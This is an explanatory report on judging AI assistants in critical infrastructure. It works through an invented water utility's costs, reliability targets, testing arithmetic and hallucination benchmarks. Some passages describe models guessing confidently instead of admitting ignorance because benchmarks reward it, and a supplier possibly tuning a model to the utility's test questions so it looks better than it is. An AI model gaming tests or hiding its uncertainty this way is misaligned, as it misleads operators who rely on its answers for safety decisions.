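Saving time on a task does not always lead to more or better work. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that Copilot had improved productivity, and users' colleagues had not noticed any improvement either.

The largest study of this gap, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracked more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more batches of code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more finished releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of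 new apps did not increase.

The explanation is that human review and release are a bottleneck. If code takes 4 hours to write and 6 hours to review and release, a tool that halves the writing time cuts the total from 10 hours to 8. Even a tool that wrote the code instantly would leave 6 hours of human work. Demirer and his co-authors estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching increase in human work, and the higher the number, the more easily one can replace the other. A value of 0.25 means that output still depends largely on how fast people can review the code.

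The study was not randomised, and the researchers warn that their figures may not carry over to other fields, but the mechanism probably does. If an operator at the utility spends 10 minutes of a five-hour pump repair looking things up, an assistant that saves 6 of those minutes shortens the repair by 2%, which customers would hardly notice.

Office workers show a similar pattern. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers and found that recent users of generative AI spent 3.8% less time working. But there was almost no correlation (0.008) between the time workers saved and the change in their output. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the gain to make their hours at work easier. These figures are all self-reported. An experiment summarised in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) found that regular users spent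 31% less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

The utility can budget for a $60,000 gain only if it pays for fewer hours or gets other work worth that much from the freed hours. Operators still benefit from easier hours, and a less hurried operator in a control room may well work more safely.

There is good evidence of real gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports three experiments, covering 4,867 developers in all, in which companies gave a coding assistant to a random selection of them. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true effect plausibly lies between 6% and 46%. Most of the trials described here also tested tools from 2024 or earlier. Demirer and his co-authors found larger effects with each new generation, so an operator buying today may save more than these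 civil servants did. Old trials are a poor reason to reject a new tool, but they show what a new trial should measure. In a water utility, that would be how soon pumps return to service and how often a crew has to go back.

### A simpler tool, and a missing target

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to ask, before choosing AI, whether an established technology would meet the need. The agencies also advise operators to count the extra hardware and security an AI system requires and to ask whether they have the people to maintain it.

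The invented utility could install an ordinary search box that opens the right manual at the right page. If that saved 4 of the 6 minutes, the assistant would save only 2 more, worth $2 an answer, and its break-even cost per escaped error would be $500. The search box might open the wrong manual, but it couldn't misquote one, because it only displays the page.

The agencies' fictional assessment of a tool that predicts generator failures has targets for downtime, maintenance cost and equipment effectiveness, but none for the most important number, which is how many failures the tool may miss.

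The downtime target counts a missed failure only by the hours it stops a machine, so a tool can meet the target while missing dangerous failures. In an invented example, a company's generators fail 20 times a year, and each unexpected failure stops a machine for 10 hours, or 200 hours in total. The tool gives warning of half the failures, and a planned repair takes only 4 hours. Downtime falls to 140 hours, a cut of 30%, which beats the agencies' target of 25% even though the tool has missed ten failures. If one of those ten throws metal across the room, it adds 10 hours to the total, the same as a blown fuse.

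The maintenance target could make this worse. The easiest way to cut maintenance costs by 15% is to inspect the generators less often now that the tool monitors them, and some of the skipped inspections would have found faults the tool missed.

The assessment also requires false alarms to be rare. Engineers set the threshold at which the tool raises an alarm, and a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed failures. A supplier that has to limit only false alarms has a reason to set the threshold too high. The assessment should also limit the share of failures the tool misses, with a separate and much lower limit for failures that could injure someone. The company could measure how many failures its existing inspections miss and use that as the baseline.

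### Rare errors, and who pays for them

The $1,500 break-even figure is an average cost per escaped error, and a rare disaster can push the true average above it. Suppose that nearly all the invented utility's escaped errors cost $50 each, but one in 10,000 leads to an accident that costs $20 million. That accident adds $2,000 to the average, bringing it to about $2,050, and the assistant loses the utility $22,000 a month.

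The utility's accounts would probably not show this. With 40 escaped errors a month, the utility would expect the accident about once in 21 years, and the chance of avoiding it for the first ten years is about 62%. Until it happened, the records would show a saving of $60,000 a month against $2,000 in damage, and a manager who relied on them would reasonably conclude that the assistant was an excellent investment.

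The manager also wouldn't know whether the figure was one in 10,000. If it were one in 100,000, the average cost would be $250 and the assistant would be a bargain. Ten years without an accident would be unsurprising in either case. An operator therefore has to consider the worst believable error separately, asking which questions could lead to it and whether the assistant needs to answer them.

The calculation also assumes that the utility pays for all the harm. If it pays only a tenth of the $20 million, and residents, businesses and the local hospital bear the rest, an escaped error costs the utility $250 on average. The utility then gains $50,000 a month from an assistant that makes the town as a whole poorer. This can happen without carelessness, because an accurate business case that counts only the utility's own costs will favor buying the assistant.

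The pressure to adopt comes from people who stand to gain from the savings. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that boards, executives and investors are pushing AI into industrial systems, which leaves less time for testing. Robert Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security for such systems, so he has a commercial interest in raising the alarm. But the incentive he describes follows from who gets the savings, and doesn't depend on his account.

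### The case for starting now

The best argument for early adoption is that waiting can also hurt people. If the generator tool would prevent one dangerous breakdown a year, then each year spent proving that it works allows a breakdown it would have prevented. A regulator who blocks the tool gets no blame for that breakdown, because nobody can say which one the tool would have caught. This argument can justify starting before the proof is complete if there is strong early evidence that the tool prevents accidents. But it depends on knowing roughly how many failures the tool catches, and the fictional assessment doesn't require that number.

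Most language-model assistants promise to save time, so the cost of delaying them is easier to calculate. Three months of testing would cost the hypothetical utility $180,000 in postponed savings. The testing is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a $20 million accident by about one percentage point.

Andrew Bordine of the engineering firm Actalent argues in POWER that electricity companies need AI because demand is soaring and their grids are complicated to modernise. He cites an October 2025 survey in which 96% of more than 160 energy executives called AI a strategic focus, while 42% were still exploring it or just starting. Bordine wants utilities to experiment first on a digital twin with no connection to the grid, and he wants a person to verify the output and make the final call. Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, whose writers are preparing a guide for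 water utilities, likewise rejects both the hype and the fear and asks what utilities should be doing with generative AI today, but neither article supports skipping the tests.

Staff shortages make the argument more urgent. Bordine quotes a Deloitte survey in which 38% of power company executives called a lack of skilled labour a core challenge. When experienced people retire, they take knowledge that isn't in any manual, and an assistant might preserve some of it. A better reason to hurry is that the people about to retire are the most able to recognise a wrong answer, so a utility that waits until they have gone will have trouble testing an assistant properly.

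The same shortage makes the assistant more dangerous once it is in use. If the invented utility's experienced operators leave and the remaining staff catch 60% of wrong answers instead of 80%, uncaught errors double to 80 a month and the break-even cost halves to $750. Suh and Oh found that less experienced workers save more time with AI, by about one percentage point for every ten years' difference in experience. The workers who save the most time with the assistant may therefore be the least able to correct it. It makes sense to have a veteran operator spend her last six months testing the assistant's answers, which is a reason to start testing early but not necessarily to start relying on the assistant.

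Advocates also point out that people make mistakes, and they are right that no one should compare AI with a perfect operator. An operator reading a manual at three in the morning may well take the figure from the wrong row. If the utility's operators got 3% of lookups wrong and acted on them, an assistant whose errors escaped detection in 0.4% of lookups would be a clear improvement. If they got only 0.2% wrong, the assistant would double the number of errors. General figures for human error don't show which is true, because reading a pump manual is a different task from reading an X-ray or typing an invoice. The utility has to give the same questions to operators with and without the assistant and mark both sets of answers. Even equal error rates may not mean equal risk, because tired operators tend to make different mistakes from one another, while an assistant can give the same wrong pressure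 to everyone who asks.

Finally, some faults appear only in use, because testers cannot anticipate everything operators will ask. An operator might type half a part number, misspell it, or ask about a pump that the utility modified in 2009. A language model bought from a supplier does not usually learn from its users' questions, although Bordine writes that AI, like people, "gets better with practice". Someone has to record the wrong answers and then change the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. Without that record, the utility will learn very little from a year of use, even if it saves money.

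Learning this way also requires that the utility can reverse the change. In an afternoon, it can switch off an assistant that answers questions about form numbers and lose nothing, but refilling two posts that it left empty because the assistant seemed to work well would be harder. Lee advises companies to keep the ability to run without AI, partly because a supplier might go out of business overnight. An early start is much easier to defend if the utility keeps those two posts filled until it has counted the assistant's errors, even though the salaries reduce the saving.

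## Setting a reliability target and working out how much testing it takes

Before the invented utility can judge its assistant's errors, it has to decide how many it would accept, which depends on what happens after a wrong answer. It can then sensibly sort the assistant's jobs by the harm a mistake could do, set a maximum error rate for each, and calculate how many trials are needed to show that the assistant stays below it.

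### What a wrong output can do

An AI system can inform a person, recommend an action, act once a person approves, or act alone.

| Role | At the invented utility | What must happen before a wrong output does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Quotes a pump's maximum pressure from a manual | An operator believes the figure and uses it |
| Recommends | Advises a lower chlorine dose | An operator accepts the advice and changes the dose |
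| Acts with approval | Prepares a new dose setting and waits for a click | An operator clicks without noticing the mistake |
| Acts alone | Changes the dose | Nothing further |

Staff have fewer chances to notice a mistake as the system does more of the work. An operator who uses it to look up a pressure still has to go to the pump, where the plate on the casing may show a different figure, whereas one who approves a prepared setting may look at nothing else. But a wrong pressure can do more damage than an AI system that switches off the corridor lights without asking, so to set a reliability target, the utility has to know both the system's role and the worst result that a wrong output could plausibly have.

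CISA and its partner agencies give the examples below of AI uses at each level of the Purdue Model of an industrial site. The agencies don't assign the roles in the last column.

| Level | The agencies' examples | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and valves | Supply data for training models and for spotting deviations | None |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | May act alone |
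| 2: supervision of one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Informs |
| 3: supervision of the whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs or give operators recommendations | Recommends |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data for threats | Informs, or acts if it is an agent |

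An operator can't get a reliability target from this table. A model at level 1 may act on its own many times a second, but it does one narrow task, and engineers can put fixed limits on its output. A language model at level 4 can give any answer to anyone who asks.

The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. By their reasoning, the utility should treat an assistant's answer about a chlorine dose as part of a safety decision, even though a person turns the valve. They warn that a hallucination gives operators false information to decide with, and they list unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage among the results. This can happen even when the assistant only supplies facts, which a narrow reading of the advice would permit because the operator still makes the decision. "Almost certainly" leaves some room for an operator with very strong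 evidence.

Such evidence is scarce even in a fairly forgiving field. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They judged none of the uses ready for industry, three close to ready and 63 fit only for research. Four studies had reached a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers favour trials of some narrow, supervised jobs, including answering operators' questions from documents, which is the invented assistant's job. Their review covers studies published up to March 2026, many of which tested models that suppliers have since replaced, so it is better evidence of how little field testing researchers had done than of what the newest models can do.

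### The sorting of defect reports

It can be misleading to call an AI job administrative because it involves only paperwork, as operators often do. Sorting defect reports in nuclear plants is one example.

Staff at a nuclear plant write a condition report when they find something wrong. Reuters Events' examples range from broken office chairs to leaks and broken piping. One plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*, and an engineer has to check each one for a failure that matters to safety. This tedious work is an obvious candidate for automation.

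According to EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), the reviewers decide how severe the problem is, which group should handle it, how much effort it deserves and what repairs to start. Nuclearn, which sells software for this job, wrote the report under contract and has little reason to be biased against automation. Even so, the report warns that putting too little effort into a defect can lead to problems including repeat events and equipment that degrades or fails.

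In a hypothetical case, a technician reports an oil leak on a backup pump. The software rates the leak as minor and sends the report to the wrong group, where nobody acts on it for five weeks. In the fourth week the plant needs the pump, and the pump seizes. The software performs a safety function even though it has no connection to the pump's controls, because its failure can lead to physical harm. If no person reviews its decisions, it also acts alone.

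The same model can have different roles at different plants. EPRI describes one utility whose model could mark a report as showing no important equipment failure or as indeterminate, but could never confirm a failure. The developers thought it could have handled about 40% of the decisions alone. The utility began by showing the model's verdict as a label to the engineers, who still made the decisions. If the engineers later stopped reading the reports marked as harmless, the model would be deciding those cases alone, even though the software had not changed.

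Elsewhere automation has apparently gone much further. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* reports that in one case Nuclearn's tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports, saved over 5,600 engineering hours and kept an accuracy of 99.95%. SJF has invested in the company and names no plant, date or method. If the figures are right, the software handled about 33,000 reports, saved about ten minutes on each and got about 17 wrong. That would be a much lower error rate than people achieve. EPRI puts human accuracy at 95 to 99% on most of these decisions, although it calls the evidence anecdotal.

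An overall accuracy figure is a poor measure of performance on the reports that matter most, because serious defects are rare. EPRI gives a usual split of about 80%, 19% and 1% between the severity classes, which would put about 380 of the 38,000 reports in the most serious class. SJF Ventures doesn't break down the 17 errors by type. If all of them were serious defects marked as minor, the software would have missed about one serious defect in 22 and still been 99.95% accurate. The errors would have put nobody in danger if they were all trivial reports, such as ones about office chairs, marked as urgent.

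It is also unclear what the software's decisions were compared with. An answer key that is wrong 1% of the time can't be used to confirm an accuracy of 99.95%, so past human decisions would not be accurate enough unless someone re-examined every case where the software disagreed with them.

As with the tool that predicts generator failures, the target therefore needs a strict limit on missed serious defects and a separate, looser one on false alarms. CISA and its partners tell operators to know how many false alarms and missed cases to expect. The limits should also apply to the whole report. EPRI calculates that software that fills in each field correctly 95% of the time will complete three fields without error on about 86% of reports, and ten fields on only about 60%.

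### Choosing the figure

EPRI offers a way to set a confidence threshold based on what correct decisions save and wrong ones cost. The software gives each decision a confidence score, and the plant automates only the decisions that score above the threshold. In EPRI's example, a correct automatic decision saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, so the best threshold is 2,400 / (2,400 + 100), or 96%. Of 100 decisions at exactly that score, 96 would be right and save $9,600, and four would be wrong and cost $9,600. Below the threshold, the plant loses money on average with each decision it automates.

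This is the utility's break-even calculation in reverse, and it is just as sensitive to rare disasters. EPRI says plants usually count only the direct cost of an error, such as reclassifying the report and misdirecting the work. If one wrong decision in 1,000 led to a $20 million equipment failure, the average cost of an error would rise by $20,000, and the threshold would rise to about 99.6%. EPRI advises plants to begin well above the threshold that minimizes cost, partly because the confidence scores are almost always somewhat inaccurate.

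Engineers who design protective systems start from the harm they want to prevent. Under IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related control systems, they estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without protection, decide how often they could tolerate it, and design the protective system to reduce the first rate to the second. Suppose a faulty dosing pump would put a dangerous amount of chlorine into the invented utility's water once in 10 years, and the utility will tolerate this once in 10,000 years. The automatic shut-off then has to make the event 1,000 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 1,000 times the utility needs it.

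The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that operate rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, it limits the chance of failure each time they are needed. For functions that operate often or continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
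| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A language model can't earn one of these levels just by passing enough trials. As the software company itemis explains, the figures cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. For mistakes in the specification or the software, the standard sets rules for how developers specify, build and check the system, which get stricter at each level. The bands are still a useful scale because they show what engineers have considered reliable enough when lives were at stake.

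Suppose the invented utility decides to accept at most one escaped error a month. The assistant answers about 14 questions an hour, so the hourly SIL scale applies. One escaped error a month is one in 730 hours, which is more than 100 times too frequent even for SIL 1 if every escaped error were dangerous. If only one in 1,000 could hurt anyone, the dangerous rate would be about 1.4 per million hours, within SIL 1. Measuring errors per answer makes the target look more demanding than it is, because one error in a month's 10,000 answers sits on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

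So the target may be adequate for questions about part numbers and pump pressures. Questions about chlorine need a separate, much stricter target, or the utility can keep them away from the assistant. CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for going back to a non-AI system but give no figures, so the utility and its regulators have to choose them.

### How many clean answers it takes

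Let p be the chance that an answer ends as an escaped error. The chance that one answer doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance of n answers in a row without an escaped error is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The utility wants a run so long that a system with an error rate of p or worse would be unlikely to get through it. By convention "unlikely" means at most 5%, which gives 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

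n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p, so n is about 3/p. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure, and to show 1 in 10,000, 29,956. By the same formula, the nuclear industry of the 1970s would have needed about 3,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, not 200, to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 reactor-years.

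At 10,000 answers a month, the utility needs about three months of answers with no escaped errors. Someone has to check every answer after the operator accepts it and before anyone acts on it. At five minutes per answer, the checking takes about 2,500 hours and costs $150,000 in wages. Deciding what to mark as wrong is a separate task.

The invented assistant would fail almost at once. It gives more than 300 answers a day, and staff miss errors in 0.4% of them, or one in 250, so the first missed error would probably occur on the first day. To meet the target, staff would have to catch 99.5% of wrong answers instead of the current 80%, or the assistant's own error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.05%. The utility can reject a bad system quickly because it needs the full three months of testing only to accept a good one.

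Good systems can fail this test too. An assistant with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, would produce at least one escaped error in about a quarter of such trials. The utility could make the test fairer by allowing one error and lengthening the trial to about 47,400 answers, or nearly five months. This keeps the confidence at 95% and raises the better assistant's chance of passing from 74% to 92%. The utility has to choose the rule before the trial begins, because if it finds an excuse for each error and restarts the count, an assistant that narrowly misses the target will eventually pass.

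Confidence of 95% means that an assistant that just fails to meet the target would pass the trial at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that an assistant that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If most of the assistants that utilities test miss the target, a fair share of those that pass will miss it too.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats each answer as an independent draw from the same pool, but operators' questions often repeat. Forty operators may ask about the same pump in the same week. If the assistant gives the right figure once, it will probably give it to most of them, so the later answers add little evidence. Suppose the trial's 29,956 answers come from only 3,000 different questions, each asked about ten times, and next year's operators will ask different ones. The trial then supports a claim closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 10,000.

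Randomness in the model complicates this, because a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Carchidi (2026) argues in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, that guaranteeing performance requires consistency as well as accuracy. The formula still applies to an inconsistent model, because testers can count random errors as easily as repeatable ones.

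Test questions also have to resemble the ones the system will face in use. Neubauer and colleagues trained a language model further on examples of fault diagnosis in air-handling units, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model also worked on air-handling units that were not in its training examples, but the researchers had to train it again for chillers and other kinds of equipment. The test score alone would have given an operator no useful evidence of how well the model diagnosed faults in chillers.

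Questions about emergencies matter most, but they may be rare in the trial. If they make up one question in 1,000, the utility's trial will contain about 30 of them, and fewer if the spring is quiet. Even if the assistant answers all 30 correctly, that shows only that its error rate on emergency questions is below about 10%. The utility would have to write several thousand realistic emergency questions and test the assistant on them separately, or tell operators not to use it in an emergency.

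The checker also has to notice every escaped error. If the checker finds only 80% of them, the utility needs about 37,400 clean answers to support the same claim. It needs even more if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the operators, which is likely if both consult the same out-of-date manual.

### When the model changes

A trial provides evidence about the system that the utility tested, so if the supplier replaces the language model, the count of clean answers strictly goes back to zero. The new model may be better on average and still get some things wrong that the old one got right. Suppose an update halves the invented assistant's wrong answers from 200 a month to 100, but 30 of those 100 are on questions the old version answered correctly. Operators have learned to trust the assistant on those questions, so they may be less likely to catch the errors.

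Smaller changes can have the same effect. The utility might add manuals to the collection that the assistant searches, reword the assistant's standing instructions or alter the amount of randomness in its answers. Even if nobody touches the software, its surroundings change. CISA and its partners warn that a model can drift, becoming less accurate as it meets data unlike the data it learned from, and that changes to a production process can cause this. Installing ten new pumps from a different manufacturer might cause drift at the utility.

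The same agencies advise operators to keep refining their AI models with new plant data, and to validate the refined models in simulation before using them. Refining is a sensible way to reduce errors, but it conflicts with gathering long clean runs because each update restarts the trial. If a supplier updates its model every two months and a trial takes three months, the utility will never finish one.

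The utility can ease the conflict by insisting on a fixed version in its contract and accepting updates only when it is ready to test them. The first trial also leaves it with almost 30,000 real questions with checked answers, which it can reuse to test each new version. A new version can answer all of them in a day, and comparing its answers with the checked ones takes much less labour than working out the answers from the manuals. This retest covers only the assistant, since no operators are there to catch errors. If the supplier has seen the questions and tuned the model to them, the results will also make the assistant look better than it is.

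### Where testing runs out

Testing can show that a system meets the utility's target, but it can't show that a system meets the strictest targets in engineering in any practical amount of time. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is the strict end of SIL 4. The formula requires about three billion hours without a failure to show this, or roughly 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and nobody could change the software in that time.

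NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli looked for ways round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One was to plot how failures become rarer as testers find and fix faults, and then project the curve forward. They concluded that this still requires an enormous amount of testing when the target failure rate is so low.

One proposed shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can cover for another. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in 100 million uses, and testers need to demonstrate only the 1-in-10,000 rate for each version. However, experiments have found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. To show that two particular versions don't do this, testers would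 need about as many trials as the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

The invented utility might try the same shortcut. With 2,995 answers and no errors, it could show that the assistant is wrong at most once in 1,000 answers. If staff then caught all 29 errors planted to test them, it could show that they miss at most one error in 10. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 on wrong answers that get past staff, with a tenth of the testing needed to show this directly. The product is valid only if staff catch the assistant's real mistakes as easily as the planted ones. A very accurate assistant's remaining mistakes may well be those that look most like correct answers, and staff could miss nearly all of them.

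In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini treat confidence in a system's reliability as a degree of belief. If an engineer at first considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, high rates become less plausible, because a system with failure rate r survives t hours with probability e^(−rt). Averaging over all rates, weighted by how plausible each now is, gives the system a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After one failure-free year, the chance of a second is one half, and the chance of 1,000 more is about one in 1,000. An engineer who claims a rate of one failure in a billion hours after a year of testing must have believed the rate was close to that before the test began.

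The arguments in both papers concern failure rates many thousands of times lower than 1 in 10,000, so they don't make testing pointless at that level. Because the arguments rest on arithmetic, better software has not weakened them. They matter to anyone proposing to let an AI system act alone on equipment that can kill people, because no practical trial could show that the system's failure rate is low enough.

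### Evidence from outside the trial

Engineers usually know who built a system, how it was built, and how similar systems have performed. This knowledge can greatly reduce the testing they need.

Suppose experts have studied the invented assistant's design and are sure that its rate of escaped errors is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, with even odds between the two. After about 3,000 clean answers, they should be 95% sure that the rate is 1 in 100,000, because an assistant with the higher rate would produce a clean run that long only about 5% of the time. That is a tenth of the 29,956 answers the formula requires. The test can be this short because the experts are certain that the rate isn't somewhere in between. An assistant with a rate of 1 in 3,000, for example, would miss the target but still pass this shorter test more than a third of the time.

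The experts might defend that assumption for a conventional program if the only doubt is whether it has one particular fault. It is difficult to justify for a language model, because the model's errors are scattered over thousands of possible questions, which makes an in-between error rate plausible.

There is also less evidence about the design of a language model. Developers of conventional safety software write down what the program must do in each situation and check the code against it, and IEC 61508 relies on that discipline where testing can't show that the software is reliable enough. No such specification exists for what a language model should say about each pump. Carchidi quotes the safety researchers Eric Marsden and Véronique Steyer, who argue that the opacity and randomness of large neural networks, and their ability to keep learning, rule out the traditional techniques for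 assuring software. Littlewood and Strigini had already concluded that even for conventional software, combining every kind of evidence lets engineers justify a higher reliability, but not one as high as one failure in a billion hours.

The utility can get better design evidence from the ordinary software around the model. A rule that blocks questions about chlorine doses is code that an engineer can read and test, and if it works, the utility no longer has to show how the assistant performs on the questions the rule blocks. Adding such a rule is usually an easier way to meet a strict target than improving the model. However, operators will phrase some chlorine questions in ways the rule doesn't recognise, so the utility also needs a failure rate for the rule.

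Another utility's experience can count too. If one had logged 20,000 clean, properly checked answers from the same version of the assistant, the invented utility could reasonably argue that it needs only 10,000 more. It would need to see the log to confirm that the pumps and questions were similar and that the other utility's staff were no better than its own at catching errors.

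## Measuring how often the system is wrong on the real task

So far the invented utility has assumed that its assistant gets 2% of answers wrong. A real operator has to find that figure by testing, and the test is easier to design if the operator has some idea why a language model gives a wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know".

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns what text is likely to look like by training on an enormous amount of it. The model learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can learn a birthday only if the training text includes it. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains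 no mistakes.

Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting if statements it assigns a high probability count as valid. The share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements it would sort wrongly. The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities closely match its training text. The utility's modification of a pump in 2009 is like a birthday, since a single record may describe it and the model may never have seen that record.

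In the second stage, post-training, developers could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

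One proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be before answering and to penalise wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. The same calculation gave the 96% threshold for automatically sorting nuclear defect reports.

The proof covers only the first stage. The explanation of the second is an argument about incentives. Three of its four proponents work at OpenAI, which trains such models, but the argument fits the large differences between current models in how often they guess. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) makes a stronger claim, taken from earlier theoretical work, that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. That may be true, but the theorem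 doesn't give a rate, and those questions may be ones that no water operator would ever ask.

### Scores of the newest models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that separates wrong answers from refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, and the models answer without tools, so they can't look anything up.

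The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. The rest of the table is calculated from the published figures, with some rounding.

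| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate, shown in the last column, as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not all questions. When Fable did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 69% of the time, whereas Carbon usually declined or gave part of the answer. The lowest rate, 4%, belongs to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon.

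Which of the two models in the table is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If declining a question does no harm, Carbon is better once a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about a pump's maximum pressure surely does more harm than that.

Newer models guess less in some cases. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra got more answers right. Those figures come from the older set of questions, so they don't belong in the table. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

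A general score can't replace a test at the plant, mainly because an error rate depends on the questions as well as the model. The benchmark's questions are difficult and the models answer from memory, whereas the utility's assistant can read manuals and gets many easy questions. Its error rate could well be far below 22%, but it could also be higher than expected if the manuals are badly scanned or contradict each other. The leading scores also come from the models' high-effort settings, and the utility may have bought a cheaper one.

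A test called GDP.pdf comes closer to the utility's work, because models must complete tasks using long professional documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages, and each model attempts every task five times. An attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate when Artificial Analysis tested it, at 31%.

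Even when given the full text, the best model missed at least one requirement in about two attempts out of three. This may be less bad than it sounds. The tasks have about 13 criteria each, and a model that met each criterion 91% of the time, independently, would pass about 31% of attempts. A failed criterion may also be an omission rather than a false statement. But an operator who needs a complete answer about isolating a pump needs all 13 steps.

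An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that averages 50% might have a 50% chance of getting each question right, or it might always get the same half right. If each question were asked five times, the first kind of model would get about 3% of questions right every time, and the second would get 50%. In its test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that a model gets right on all five attempts, because an analyst's answers are useful only if nobody has to recheck them. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would score about 59% on this measure.

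### A measurement at the plant

The hypothetical utility should start with real questions from its operators. It can draw 1,000 at random from the assistant's log or, before installation, from calls to the engineering desk. It should keep the original wording, because tidying "max press p14 ??" into a proper sentence makes the test easier than the real task. As with emergencies, the utility also needs a set of rare questions, about floods, power cuts and unusual equipment. It should report those results separately so that they don't distort the everyday error rate.

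Next, experts write the right answers from the current manuals before they see any of the assistant's, because someone who reads a fluent answer first may search the manual for a line that supports it. At ten minutes a question, writing the answers takes about 170 hours and costs $10,000 in wages. Having two experts work separately doubles both figures, but is worthwhile for questions that could lead to harm. Their disagreements will expose ambiguous questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones but means landlines, so no one can judge the answer from the question alone. If an operator asks about "the north pump" and there are two, the assistant should ask which one the operator means.

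The utility then needs perhaps 100 questions whose answers aren't in the documents, such as questions about a pump it doesn't own or a temperature limit the manufacturer never published. The only right response is that the documents don't contain the answer. Without these questions, a model that always guesses could score higher than one that declines when the answer is missing. An assistant that refused every question would never give a wrong answer, so the utility should also count how often the assistant declines questions whose answers are in the documents.

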